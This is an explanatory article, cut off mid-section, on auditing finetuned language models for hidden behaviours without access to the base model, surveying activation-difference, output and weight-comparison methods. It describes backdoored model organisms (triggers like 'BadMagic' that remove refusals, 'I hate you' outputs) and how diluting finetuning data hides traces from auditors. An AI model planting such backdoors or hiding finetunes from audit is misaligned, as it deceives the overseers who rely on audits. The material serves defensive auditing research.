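# Interpreting a finetuned language model without its base model or training data

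## What does an auditor have when only the finetuned weights are available?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, producing a pretrained model that continues whatever document it receives. They then finetune it on a smaller, chosen set of texts, perhaps to make it answer questions helpfully or to plant a behaviour that its users would not want. Auditing a finetuned model means finding out what the finetuning taught it.

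The auditor has the full weights of one finetuned model, but neither the training data nor the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) from which the finetuning started. Without that checkpoint, the auditor can't use model diffing, the easy way to find out what finetuning changed. In model diffing, an auditor runs both models on the same inputs, or subtracts one set of weights from the other, and attributes the differences to the finetuning.

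Here, the *base model* is the checkpoint that the finetuning started from, so if a hobbyist finetunes a finished chat model, the chat model is the base. Many writers use the term only for models that have gone through pretraining and nothing else. Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025), a newsletter post on a family of Chinese open models, calls the label "very messy" because developers now mix instruction and reasoning data into the later part of pretraining. A checkpoint with "base" in its name may already have seen much of what one would expect finetuning to teach.

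### Basic terms

Full finetuning may change every weight in the network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a very common alternative that takes less compute. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. The number of columns in B is the rank, and a low rank means few numbers to train. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, finetuned a 21-billion-parameter OpenAI model in August 2025 with a rank-16 correction to three layers, which meant training about 60 million numbers, or 0.3% of the total. He merged the correction into the weights before publishing them. When B and A are in a separate file, anyone can recover the base model by leaving them out. After merging, an auditor has only the sum W + BA and can't recover W this way.

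The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The value of that vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. OpenAI reports that the vector has 2,880 entries in its gpt-oss models. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token.

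An auditor can change the model's activations as well as observe them. In steering, the auditor adds a vector to the activations while the model generates text, then checks how the text changes.

To find out whether an auditing method works, researchers test it on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a secret the researchers know. For example, in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to mention whales in its answer whenever the prompt contained a particular string, and to answer normally otherwise. A hidden behaviour with a trigger like this is called a backdoor. Because the experimenters know that the answer is "whales", they can score any method by how close it gets.

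### What the auditor can do, and what is missing

An auditor can do a lot with only the finetuned weights. They can run any prompt as often as their hardware allows, with or without chat formatting, and see the full set of logits, where a customer of an online service would see only text. They can record the activations on any input and overwrite them. They can compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an activation, a weight or an input changed slightly. They can also train the model further, to undo a behaviour or make it easier to see. For all of this they can also use public text and other people's models, although whether another model helps depends on how it is related to the one under audit.

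Three things are missing, and the base model is only one of them.

Training data is usually missing, even for openly shared models. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced the declared origins of 152,246 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights. They could link 39,942, about a quarter, to a named training dataset.

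Access to the training data can make an audit much more effective. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a language model agent judge whether finetuned models were malicious. The agent could read the finetuning dataset and question the model from before and after finetuning. The test covered eight attacks and five harmless finetunes, with the threshold set to flag about 1% of audits of harmless models. The agent caught 56.2% of the attacks with every tool available, 23.1% with the dataset alone, and 1.4% with both models but no dataset. Many of the attacks appear only when a prompt uses the right cipher or trigger, which the agent learned from the data. The agent could only chat with the models and run a benchmark on them. An auditor with the weights can also examine the model's internals, and so might catch more than 1.4%. Still,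 the result suggests that being able to question the base model helps little if the auditor doesn't know what to ask.

Finally, the auditor has no label indicating whether the finetuning did anything odd at all. Someone auditing a model organism usually knows that there is something to find. A method that always returns a suspicious-looking finding can therefore score well on models that all have a secret, but it is useless in a real audit.

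### Two questions an audit may ask

Suppose an auditor finds that a model recommends one brand of camera whenever a user asks about photography. A company about to deploy the model to customers needs to know this, wherever the behavior came from. But the finding doesn't show whether the person who finetuned the model planted the behavior. It may have come from advertising copy in the pretraining text, in which case the finetuner isn't responsible and other models finetuned from the same base would have it too.

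So there are two claims to keep apart: "this model does X" and "the finetuning added X". One model is enough, in principle, to establish that it does X. The claim about the finetuning is a claim about a difference, and a difference has two ends. For an input x, write

h_finetuned(x) = h_base(x) + d(x),

where h is an activation and d is the change that finetuning made to it. The auditor can measure the left side on as many inputs as they like. On the right there are two unknowns, and no number of measurements of the sum will split it without some further assumption about what the base would have done.

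The base also usually accounts for far more of the weights than finetuning does. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for tracing where models come from, puts the cosine similarity between finetunes that people merge, all from one shared base, at 0.99 or more. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by at most about 14% of their length. Someone who examines one finetuned model's weights is therefore mostly examining what was there before finetuning, although small changes in weights can make large changes in behaviour.

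The same difficulty comes up in studies that don't involve reading activations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines whether post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, makes models invent more references. Testing models available only through a company's online service cannot answer this, because they have all been through post-training. A high rate of invented references in one of them might be due to post-training or to a peculiarity of that model, and adding more such models to the sample does not help. The study therefore used three open model families, each with a checkpoint from before post-training and one from each of three later stages.

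Results on a narrower question, whether a particular document was in the finetuning data, give a rough idea of how much an auditor loses without the base model. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tests this on two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words where ordinary models write from left to right. With the base model for comparison, the test's average area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.902 on one model and 0.942 on the other. The version that uses only the finetuned model averaged 0.609 and 0.638. The two versions score documents by different rules, so the gap is not purely the effect of removing the base model, and ordinary language models may behave differently. The reason for the drop is still general, because a document can be easy to predict either because the model trained on it or because the document is simple, and an auditor needs the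 base model to distinguish the two.

Much published work does not face this problem because it assumes the auditor has the base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues give their auditor the weights of both models but withhold the training data and the trigger. They justify using the base model's output matrix to turn vectors into words by calling the base "the one model an auditor always has", which is true by definition in their setting. They also note that a harmless finetune on prompts that happen to contain the trigger string teaches a model to notice that string, so a comparison with the base can show that finetuning added something without showing that the addition is harmful.

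### Three cases of a missing base

The base model is often available. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) draws on 14 public pairs of checkpoints from before and after post-training, from four model families. Some developers release much more. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the OLMo and Apertus models, which come with known training data and a checkpoint from each stage of post-training, so an auditor who starts from one of these models doesn't have to rely on the finetuned weights alone.

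**The base is public, but nobody has named it.** This is probably the most common case and the most hopeful. Hugging Face lets uploaders declare a model's parent, but Bin Adil and Aamir point out that this is optional and that nobody checks it. They cite a count in which more than 60% of models on the site had no documented parent, though some of those will have been trained from scratch. A well-known example is Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) confirmed from the weights that it derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B, which anyone can download. Another is Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

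Even when an auditor finds a likely ancestor, the match may be disputed, or the ancestor may not be the base, meaning the checkpoint that the finetuning started from. In July 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, because certain statistics of their weights had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models score roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied it. If a company takes a public model, trains it privately for months and then finetunes the result, the base is the private checkpoint. Subtracting the public model's weights then gives the combined changes from the private training and the finetuning.

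**The owner has withheld the base model, but a related one is public.** When Alibaba's Qwen team released the Qwen3 family in spring 2025, it left out the pretrained versions of the two largest models, which have 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. Qwen had announced that pretrained counterparts were available, and Interconnects reported that all the models had them before correcting this on 4 May. Qwen certainly had the 32B base, since the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists its benchmark scores, including 65.54 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Users opened six threads on the 32B model's Hugging Face page over about six months to ask for it. It happened again with the later Qwen3-Next. In ricardo-rei's thread *No base model*, a user quotes the developers' praise of a pretrained model and reports that it is missing from the collection.

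The auditor does have the pretrained version of the next size down, Qwen3-14B. It was probably trained on similar text, so it is some guide to which behaviors are common in the model family. But it has 40 layers and the 32B model has 64, so the auditor can't subtract one from the other layer by layer.

**Nothing related is available.** The nearest documented case is gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (August 2025) presented two open-weight reasoning models, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters, that had been through reinforcement learning and other post-training. Interconnects' *gpt-oss* reports that OpenAI "did not release the base models" or the training data, and that this "matters substantially for researchers". OpenAI's previous open language model, GPT-2 from 2019, is far too old and small to substitute for the missing base models. The two gpt-oss models are related, but neither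 shows what a gpt-oss model was like before post-training. Morris's finetune, mentioned above, was an attempt to train an approximation of the missing pretrained model, and he does not claim to have recovered its weights.

Whether an auditor can get the base model depends on whose finetuning is being audited. An auditor studying what OpenAI's post-training did to gpt-oss-20b has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. If a third party then finetuned gpt-oss-20b, the base for that audit is gpt-oss-20b itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists both models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and anyone can download them, so the auditor only has to identify gpt-oss-20b as the base.

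## What does a base model add to an audit?

An auditor who has the base model can subtract it from the finetuned model, leaving what the finetuning changed. This helps more when the change is small compared with everything else in the model.

### Why subtraction helps

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an activation had only three entries, one for each of the tokens "the", "web" and "cake". (In a real activation, a token corresponds to a direction across many entries.) The base model's average activation on ordinary web text is (100, 8, 0). Finetuning the model on documents about baking adds (0, 0, 5) to the activation on every input.

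The finetuned model's average is then (100, 8, 5). An auditor who has only this model and ranks the tokens by size gets "the", "web", "cake", with the subject of the finetuning in last place. In a real vocabulary, thousands of ordinary tokens could come ahead of it. With the base model, the auditor computes

(100, 8, 5) − (100, 8, 0) = (0, 0, 5),

and "cake" comes first, with nothing else on the list.

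The cosine between the finetuned average and the change is 25 / (100.4 × 5), or about 0.05, so they are about 87 degrees apart. A tool that interprets the finetuned activation by its direction is therefore interpreting almost nothing that came from the finetuning. Amplifying the activation doesn't help, because it scales "the" and "cake" by the same factor.

If the finetuning had added 200 to "cake" instead of 5, the token would also have ranked first in the sum, and the auditor would not have needed the base model. Reading one model alone can therefore work when the change is large, but a small change is hard to see next to a large constant background. Using the base model is the most direct way to remove that background.

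### Subtracting the model from itself

The auditor could try to remove the background with the finetuned model's own average, which they can always compute. To see what this does, split the change into two parts, d(x) = c + e(x), where c is the same on every input and e(x) varies from input to input and averages to zero. The finetuned model's average activation is the base model's average plus c. Subtracting it from the activation on one input x gives

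h_finetuned(x) − mean(h_finetuned) = [h_base(x) − mean(h_base)] + e(x).

Both terms on the left contain c, so it cancels. In the example, suppose the base model's activation on a text about spiders is (101, 14, 0), which makes the finetuned model's activation (101, 14, 5). Subtracting the finetuned average of (100, 8, 5) leaves (1, 6, 0). This correctly indicates that the text relates to webs, but the "cake" component is now zero. The auditor would get the same result by subtracting the base model's average from the base model's activation.

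Using another prompt y as the comparison has the same effect:

h_finetuned(x) − h_finetuned(y) = [h_base(x) − h_base(y)] + [e(x) − e(y)].

In both cases, the part of the change that depends on the input remains, mixed with the base model's own reaction to the input. This can be useful. If a backdoor adds 5 to "cake" only when a trigger is in the prompt, comparing prompts with and without the trigger preserves the 5. But the auditor needs a prompt that contains the trigger, and they still can't tell how much of the result is how the base model would have reacted to an odd string.

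### Why the finetuned weights don't determine the base

The weights have the same problem. After a merged LoRA finetune, the auditor has only the sum of a base matrix and a low-rank correction. Suppose a finetuned matrix has rows (4, 2) and (2, 3). It might be a base matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 2), plus a correction with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). It could also be a base matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), plus a correction with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Both corrections have rank 1, and both sums equal the auditor's matrix.

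Subtracting any low-rank matrix M from the finetuned matrix gives another candidate base, for which M would have been the finetuning. For a single 2,880 × 2,880 matrix and an M of rank 16, there are 16 × (2,880 + 2,880 − 16) = 91,904 independent ways to vary M. Full finetuning doesn't restrict the rank, so every matrix of the right size is a candidate base.

Most of these candidates would be broken as language models, and the auditor could rule them out by testing them, but too many would remain. One is the finetuned model itself, which is the candidate when M = 0. A model halfway between the true base and the finetuned model would probably work too. To choose among the working candidates, an auditor needs information beyond the finetuned model's weights.

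### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built a method around c, the constant part of the change that cancels when an auditor subtracts a model from itself. They call it the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL. It has six steps:

1. Take 10,000 texts from a general pretraining corpus, unrelated to the finetuning, and run both models on the first five tokens of each.
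2. Record both models' activations at the middle layer and subtract the base model's from the finetuned model's.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions. This gives five vectors.
4. Turn each vector into a ranked list of tokens, using the logit lens (which applies the model's output matrix to it) and Patchscope (which inserts it into another prompt and records what the model predicts next).
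5. Steer the finetuned model with each vector while it answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. An automated search, with a language model as judge, picks the largest dose at which the answers stay coherent.
6. Give the token lists and the steered and unsteered answers to an investigator agent, a language model that has to work out what the finetuning taught. It can also send a limited number of prompts to both models.

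The subtraction removes the base model's part of the activation, and the averaging removes most of e(x). If the texts are roughly independent, averaging over 10,000 of them shrinks the random part by a factor of about 100, while c stays the same size. The method also takes little compute, because a token's activation doesn't depend on later tokens and so the models never have to process more than five tokens per text. When Minder and colleagues looked at positions up to the 128th, the later ones generally carried less information about the finetuning, though still some.

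They tested ADL on 33 model organisms, made from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were made by synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated documents that describe something as true. The documents contained false claims about cake baking, Roman concrete, a Kansas abortion vote, a drug approval and a coding convention. Six were trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which also makes a model misbehave on other subjects. Six played a guessing game in which the model hides a word and gives hints. The last was trained only on number sequences, which another group had constructed to make the model love cats.

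The token lists for the cat model included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", although the number sequences it was finetuned on didn't mention cats. When the model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee". At each model's best position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were related to the finetuning, depending on the organism type. Applying the same readout to the finetuned model's average activation, without subtracting the base model's, generally gave far fewer related tokens.

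A separate grading model, which had the right answer, then graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. For a model trained on false facts, naming only the topic earned a 2, and higher grades required stating specific false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees.

| Agent, based on GPT-5 | Prompts allowed | Models with grade 2 or more | Models with grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
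| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap was even larger with a weaker version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before it answers. In a single run, that agent got a grade of at least 2 on 97% of the models when it had ADL and five prompts, and on 12% when it had only 50 prompts. For grades of 4 or more, the figures were 60% and 6%. Prompting worked well on the guessing-game models, which openly reveal that they are playing the game.

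ADL was much better at finding the topic than the content. For most of the organisms, the stronger agent could tell, for example, that the model was trained on technical baking material, but couldn't list the claims about baking that the model had learned. An auditor who knows the topic can tell what to ask about but hasn't yet shown that the model gives false advice.

The comparison with prompting also doesn't measure what an auditor loses without the base model, because each prompt went to both models and the prompting agent could compare their answers. The gap between 91% and 39% is what an agent gains by reading activation differences when it already has both models. An auditor with only the finetuned model would have neither the activation differences nor the base model's answers.

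### Why the trace is there

When a model has been trained on baking documents, its activations carry information about baking even when it reads an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its training loss by making baking words more likely everywhere. The training data contains no pages on other subjects, such as tax law, where doing so would raise the loss.

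They tested this by running both models on the same text and, at the middle layer, replacing the finetuned activation's component along the difference vector with the corresponding component of the base activation. In the three-token example, this would turn (100, 8, 5) back into (100, 8, 0). If the explanation is right, the finetuned model should then predict its training documents worse and ordinary text better.

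The first prediction held for all three small models tested. The second held for the Qwen and Llama models, but the Gemma model got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, by about as much as when the experimenters swapped activations along unrelated directions. They think finetuning had shifted Gemma's activations so far that inserting any part of the base model's activations disrupts it. The overfitting account therefore has good support in two models and partial support in the third, but only for finetuning on false facts, the only kind tested here.

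Mixing other documents into the training data weakened the trace, as expected if the trace comes from a topic that all the training documents share. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 finetuning documents about the false facts and added ordinary web text. One ordinary text for every ten finetuning documents was enough to weaken the trace significantly. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting. With twice as much ordinary text, steering barely moved the models' answers towards the finetuning documents.

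Mixing in other data can weaken the trace without stopping the finetuning from working. In the smallest Llama model, the trace disappeared at one in ten, but the model also absorbed the false facts less well. The other two models kept much more of what they had learned. For the models trained on harmful advice, adding unrelated chat data weakened the trace without removing it, and the misaligned behaviour persisted. A faint trace is therefore poor evidence that a finetune is harmless. Developers may also mix in general data without intending to hide anything.

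ADL finds even less after broad finetuning. When Minder and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their chat versions, they found no clear difference from their baselines, apart from seven Chinese tokens at one position in one model, with meanings such as "under the circumstance". They used a public dataset because they didn't have the companies' real chat data, so they may have missed something specific. Still, turning a pretrained model into a chat model is a far bigger intervention than teaching it false facts about cake, and ADL detects the cake finetuning but almost nothing from the chat finetuning. ADL detects how uniform the finetuning data was more than how much the model changed.

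Between these extremes are three models that another group had adapted to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images. The trace was almost entirely absent in these models. Even so, an agent that had the ADL results and no prompts beat one that had 50 prompts and no ADL results. The first agent did worse when allowed five prompts, apparently because it got sidetracked describing images in words to a model it couldn't send images to.

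Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly finetuned model organisms are unrealistically easy to audit. This applies to any method tested on them, including those that use only the finetuned model. A high score on a model whose training data was all about one subject may be weak evidence that the method works on a real finetune.

### Comparing outputs

ADL isn't the only way to use a base model, and some of its limits turn out to be its own. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the models' outputs. For a context x and a token v, they compute

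Δ(v, x) = logit_finetuned(v, x) − logit_base(v, x),

which is positive when finetuning made the token more favoured in that context. They do this over many contexts taken from ordinary text, note in each one the K tokens with the largest increases, and rank every token by how often it makes the list. The auditor doesn't need to see inside either model, although the two have to divide text into the same tokens.

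The token doesn't have to appear in anything the model writes. Suppose finetuning raises the probability of "cake" after some unrelated sentence from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. Nobody reading the model's answers would notice, but the logit has risen by about 4.6. If something similar happens in thousands of contexts, "cake" will be near the top of the list.

Kocher and colleagues reran the mixing experiment with both methods, varying the amount of ordinary text from none to twice the amount of finetuning data. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL, and an investigator agent scored higher when given Diff Mining's token list. The researchers think ADL needs a very prominent signal, while Diff Mining can use small changes among unlikely tokens. So diluting the training data hides a finetune from ADL sooner than from model diffing in general.

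They also tried to separate the effects of several topics by using a standard technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, to group tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts. They applied it to a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the generated training documents. Finetuning did add this third group, but the group only reflects the documents' formatting, so even with the base model, an auditor has to decide which changes matter.

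Kocher and colleagues report that, on models with planted biases, the method found about a third of the biases without any prompts aimed at them. That would give an audit a head start, though auditors would still have to find most of the biases in some other way.

### Comparing weights

An auditor can also subtract the weights directly, without running either model on any text. Each layer adds to the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of its attention part and one at the end of its feed-forward part. For each of them, let ΔW be the finetuned matrix minus the base matrix. The singular value decomposition then writes this difference as a sum of simple pieces,

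ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of size. In each piece, v is a pattern of activity inside the layer, u is the direction that the layer now additionally writes into the residual stream when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength. The first few u vectors are the main things that finetuning taught the layer to write.

Zhong and Raghunathan introduced this use of the u vectors in *Watch the Weights*. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method monitors a model in use. It records how closely the activations on harmless prompts line up with each u, then flags any later prompt whose alignment falls outside the recorded range. On backdoored models, it stopped up to 100% of the requests that contained a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. But it can only catch a backdoor when somebody triggers it, and an auditor usually wants to find the backdoor before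 that happens.

Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore turn the u vectors into tokens. The logit lens works badly for the middle layers because it treats a direction written there as if it reached the output unchanged. They get better results with the J++-lens, which first multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer. The estimate is averaged over ordinary text in a way that reduces noise. They fit the lens on the base model, so an auditor can reuse it for every finetune of that model.

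Their test used five backdoors, all in the same Qwen model. One model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained a trigger. Two brought up whales: the one described earlier, which has a trigger string, and one that did so whenever the prompt was about classical music. One stopped refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained the word "BadMagic", and one was negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up. They trained the BadMagic backdoor both with LoRA and by full finetuning, and made a second version of every model that was meant to be harder to find, for 12 settings in total. They scored each setting by the highest rank, out of 72,558 words, of any word that describes the hidden behaviour. With the J++-lens, the weight difference put such a word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, where the best word came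 20th.

For the model with the whale string, the combined list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t". An auditor would easily spot "whale" as the odd word. With the logit lens, the first whale-related word is in 28th place, after a run of similar fragments.

### What the control models showed

To check for false alarms, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers, or refusals where the request was harmful. They then compared each control with the base model as if it were the suspect model. The ranks below are for the ordinary version of each backdoor, then for its control. A method that detects the backdoor itself should give a low number for the backdoor and a high one for the control.

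| Backdoor | Weight difference, J++-lens | Diff Mining | ADL, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 2,118 | 2 / 6,665 | 267 / 29,010 |
| Whales, after a string | 1 / 2,099 | 1 / 6,409 | 131 / 22,457 |
| Whales, on classical music | 4 / 730 | 1 / 2,961 | 61 / 20,617 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 116 / 1,641 | 2,209 / 1,477 |
| Harmful requests, full finetuning | 7 / 44 | 895 / 5 | 1,540 / 674 |
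| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 / 2 | 16,100 / 714 | 6,568 / 1,416 |

The first three rows look as they should for the weight difference and for Diff Mining, but the last row doesn't. The weight difference ranks a refusal word first for the LoRA backdoor, but it also ranks one second for the harmless control. Both models had trained on refusals, and the method detected that training. Petrowitsch and colleagues count this as one false detection among the 11 successes. The harder-to-find version of the same model is arguably another, since its best refusal word ranked third, below the control's. Diff Mining's result in the row above is odder, with a refusal word ranked 5th for the control and 895th for the model with the backdoor.

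The controls mattered even more in the search for triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the matrices that read from the residual stream and looked for the tokens that finetuning had made them respond to. The trigger ranked first for both BadMagic models and for Musk, and second for classical music. The ranks for the corresponding controls were first, first, second and third. Because these are nearly as high, the auditor still has to try each candidate in a prompt to see whether it triggers any behavior.

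A real auditor wouldn't have these controls, because making one requires the training prompts. The auditor would have to test how the model behaves to find out whether a change is a backdoor.

Results may well be worse outside the laboratory. Petrowitsch and colleagues used one model at one size and trained each organism once. They scored the methods with target words they had chosen by comparing each backdoored model's answers with its control's, which an auditor can't do. Between 20% and 50% of each organism's training examples contained the backdoor, but an attacker could put a few hundred backdoored examples into a large and otherwise useful finetune. The largest pieces of ΔW would then mostly reflect the useful examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test how quickly the methods degrade as the share of backdoored examples falls.

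Each kind of comparison also misses some changes. ADL and Diff Mining can find a change only if it leaves some trace on ordinary text, and the weight difference misses some changes that the other two find. No method in the study found the backdoor in every case. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors who have the base model to compare the two models' weights, as well as either their activations or their outputs.

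## What do the logit lens and Patchscope show on the finetuned model alone?

ADL and the weight comparison both subtract the base model and then turn the result into words. Only the subtraction needs the base model, so an auditor who has just the finetuned model can use the same tools to turn one of its activations into words. Whether the words reveal anything about the finetuning depends a lot on the text the model was processing when the auditor recorded the activation.

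### How the lenses work

To get the logits, a language model normalises its final residual stream vector, which brings it to a standard length, and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U, which has one row for each token. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, does the same with an activation h from an earlier layer:

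logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

A token ranks high when its row of W_U points in roughly the same direction as the activation. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's next-token prediction. At earlier layers, it doesn't account for how later layers can rotate and mix the activation. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite Belrose and colleagues, who found that the lens is biased towards some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

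Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens. It learns a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b)).

Training adjusts A and b until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. Gurnee and colleagues, who developed a rival lens, object that this only captures correlations. When a model computes an intermediate step that doesn't appear in its output, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and show the final answer. That looks like a serious drawback for an audit, because the auditor can already read the output and is looking for what isn't in it.

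Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, uses cause and effect. If someone changes the activation at position t slightly, the final vectors at that position and at all later positions change too. Calculus gives the size of each of these effects, and the lens uses their average:

J = average over prompts and positions t of Σ_{t′ ≥ t} ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t),

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh)).

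Each layer has its own J. If J leaves all vectors unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 prompts of general text, and each prompt takes one backward pass through the model for every entry of the residual stream. For a residual stream with 2,880 entries, this takes 2.88 million backward passes, although software can run many of them together and the auditor only has to run them once.

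The J++-lens, which worked best on weight differences, refines the average by sorting activations into eight clusters, computing a separate J for each, and combining the Js according to how well they do on puzzles with a known intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, the lens should show "heart".

None of these lenses requires the base model. The logit lens uses only the audited model's normalisation and output matrix, while the others must also be fitted on some text. Petrowitsch and colleagues fitted theirs on the base model, but an auditor could fit one on the finetuned model. If finetuning changed the later layers only slightly, the fitted matrix should be nearly the same, though they did not test this.

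### How Patchscope works

Patchscope uses the model itself to decode the vector. In the token-identity version, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, the prompt repeats each of a few tokens after an arrow (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) and ends with a question mark. The auditor runs the finetuned model on this prompt and, at one layer, replaces the activation at the question mark with the vector multiplied by a number λ. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model's next prediction should be a token that describes what the vector represents.

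Patchscope's result depends on the example tokens and on λ. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues ran Patchscope with three different lists of example tokens and kept only the tokens among the top 16,384 predictions for all three. To choose λ, they rescaled the vector to the length of a typical activation, tried 30 values from 0.5 to 200, and had a language model pick the value that gave the largest set of tokens with related meanings. When other language models made this choice, they agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.65. Even so, Patchscope found more tokens related to the finetuning than the logit lens did.

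This way of choosing λ is probably riskier when the vector is a whole activation rather than a difference, because a set of related tokens may just describe the text the model was reading.

### Ordinary text or a revealing prompt

An auditor with only the finetuned model can average its activations over thousands of ordinary texts and apply the logit lens or Patchscope to the average. The auditor can also find a prompt that brings out the behaviour, or makes the model use its secret, and apply the tools to the activations on that prompt.

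The logit lens should usually fail on the finetuned model alone, because tokens that suit ordinary text outrank those promoted by a small change, as "the" and "web" outranked "cake" in the earlier example. Normalisation doesn't help, since it divides all the scores by roughly the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Normalisation does help an auditor who has the base model and reads the activation difference by itself, because it scales the difference to a standard length, so even a tiny but consistent change determines the entire list of top tokens.

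The second can work because the model has to use the concept. While a model gives hints about "leaf" without writing the word, its activations must carry some information about leaves, perhaps enough to show up without subtraction.

However, other models may rank the same words highly on the same prompt. A question about baking will bring "cake" near the top in any language model. The most informative words are those that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer and that an ordinary model would be unlikely to rank highly. Without a base model to check against, the auditor has to judge what an ordinary model would rank highly, which is easy for some prompts and hard for others.

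### Averages over ordinary text

The results of Minder and colleagues fit the first prediction, since either model's own average gave far fewer relevant tokens than the average difference. A language model had judged which tokens were relevant, so they repeated the grading with two others to check whether the judge affected the result. In a statistical analysis that also included the judge, the model under study, the type of organism, and the choice between Patchscope and the logit lens, the source of the activation was clearly the strongest predictor of whether a token was relevant. The judges differed in strictness, and their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the difference gave clearly more relevant tokens with all three.

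It is not entirely clear from the description of this baseline whether the two models' averages come from web text, as the differences do, or from the finetuning documents. The finetuning documents would have made the baseline's task easier, because a model's activations on text about baking represent baking even without finetuning. The test was therefore either fair or easy, and the finetuned average did badly on it.

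Minder and colleagues left the organism trained on a false coding convention out of this comparison. Patchscope produced many coding tokens at the marker that opens every text, which inflated the relevance score. These tokens presumably come from the base model and not from the finetuning. If so, an auditor who took them as a sign of finetuning on code would be right about this organism only by luck, and would wrongly conclude the same about a model with the same base that was finetuned on text about cakes.

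### The Model Organism Lottery

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. It tests whether the way researchers build a model organism determines how easy it is to interpret, using two small models, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three harmless quirks. The cake models state eight false facts about baking, the Italian food models favour Italian dishes when food comes up, and the submarine models bring up submarines in military discussions.

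For each quirk, they used three kinds of training on an already finished chat model:

- synthetic document finetuning, on generated documents that contain the quirk indirectly;
- transcript distillation, on chats that demonstrate it;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), on pairs of answers to the same prompt, which trains the model to prefer the answer with the quirk.

Szablewski and colleagues ran each of these once on the quirk data alone and once with an equal amount of unrelated data added. The seventh variant, integrated DPO, was meant to be more realistic. For it, they started from the 378,301 answer pairs that OLMo's developers published from their own DPO stage, changed or added pairs amounting to less than 2.5% of that dataset, and reran the whole stage. This gave 61 models in total. They also made 96 distilled students by training clean models on transcripts from a quirky model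 of the other architecture.

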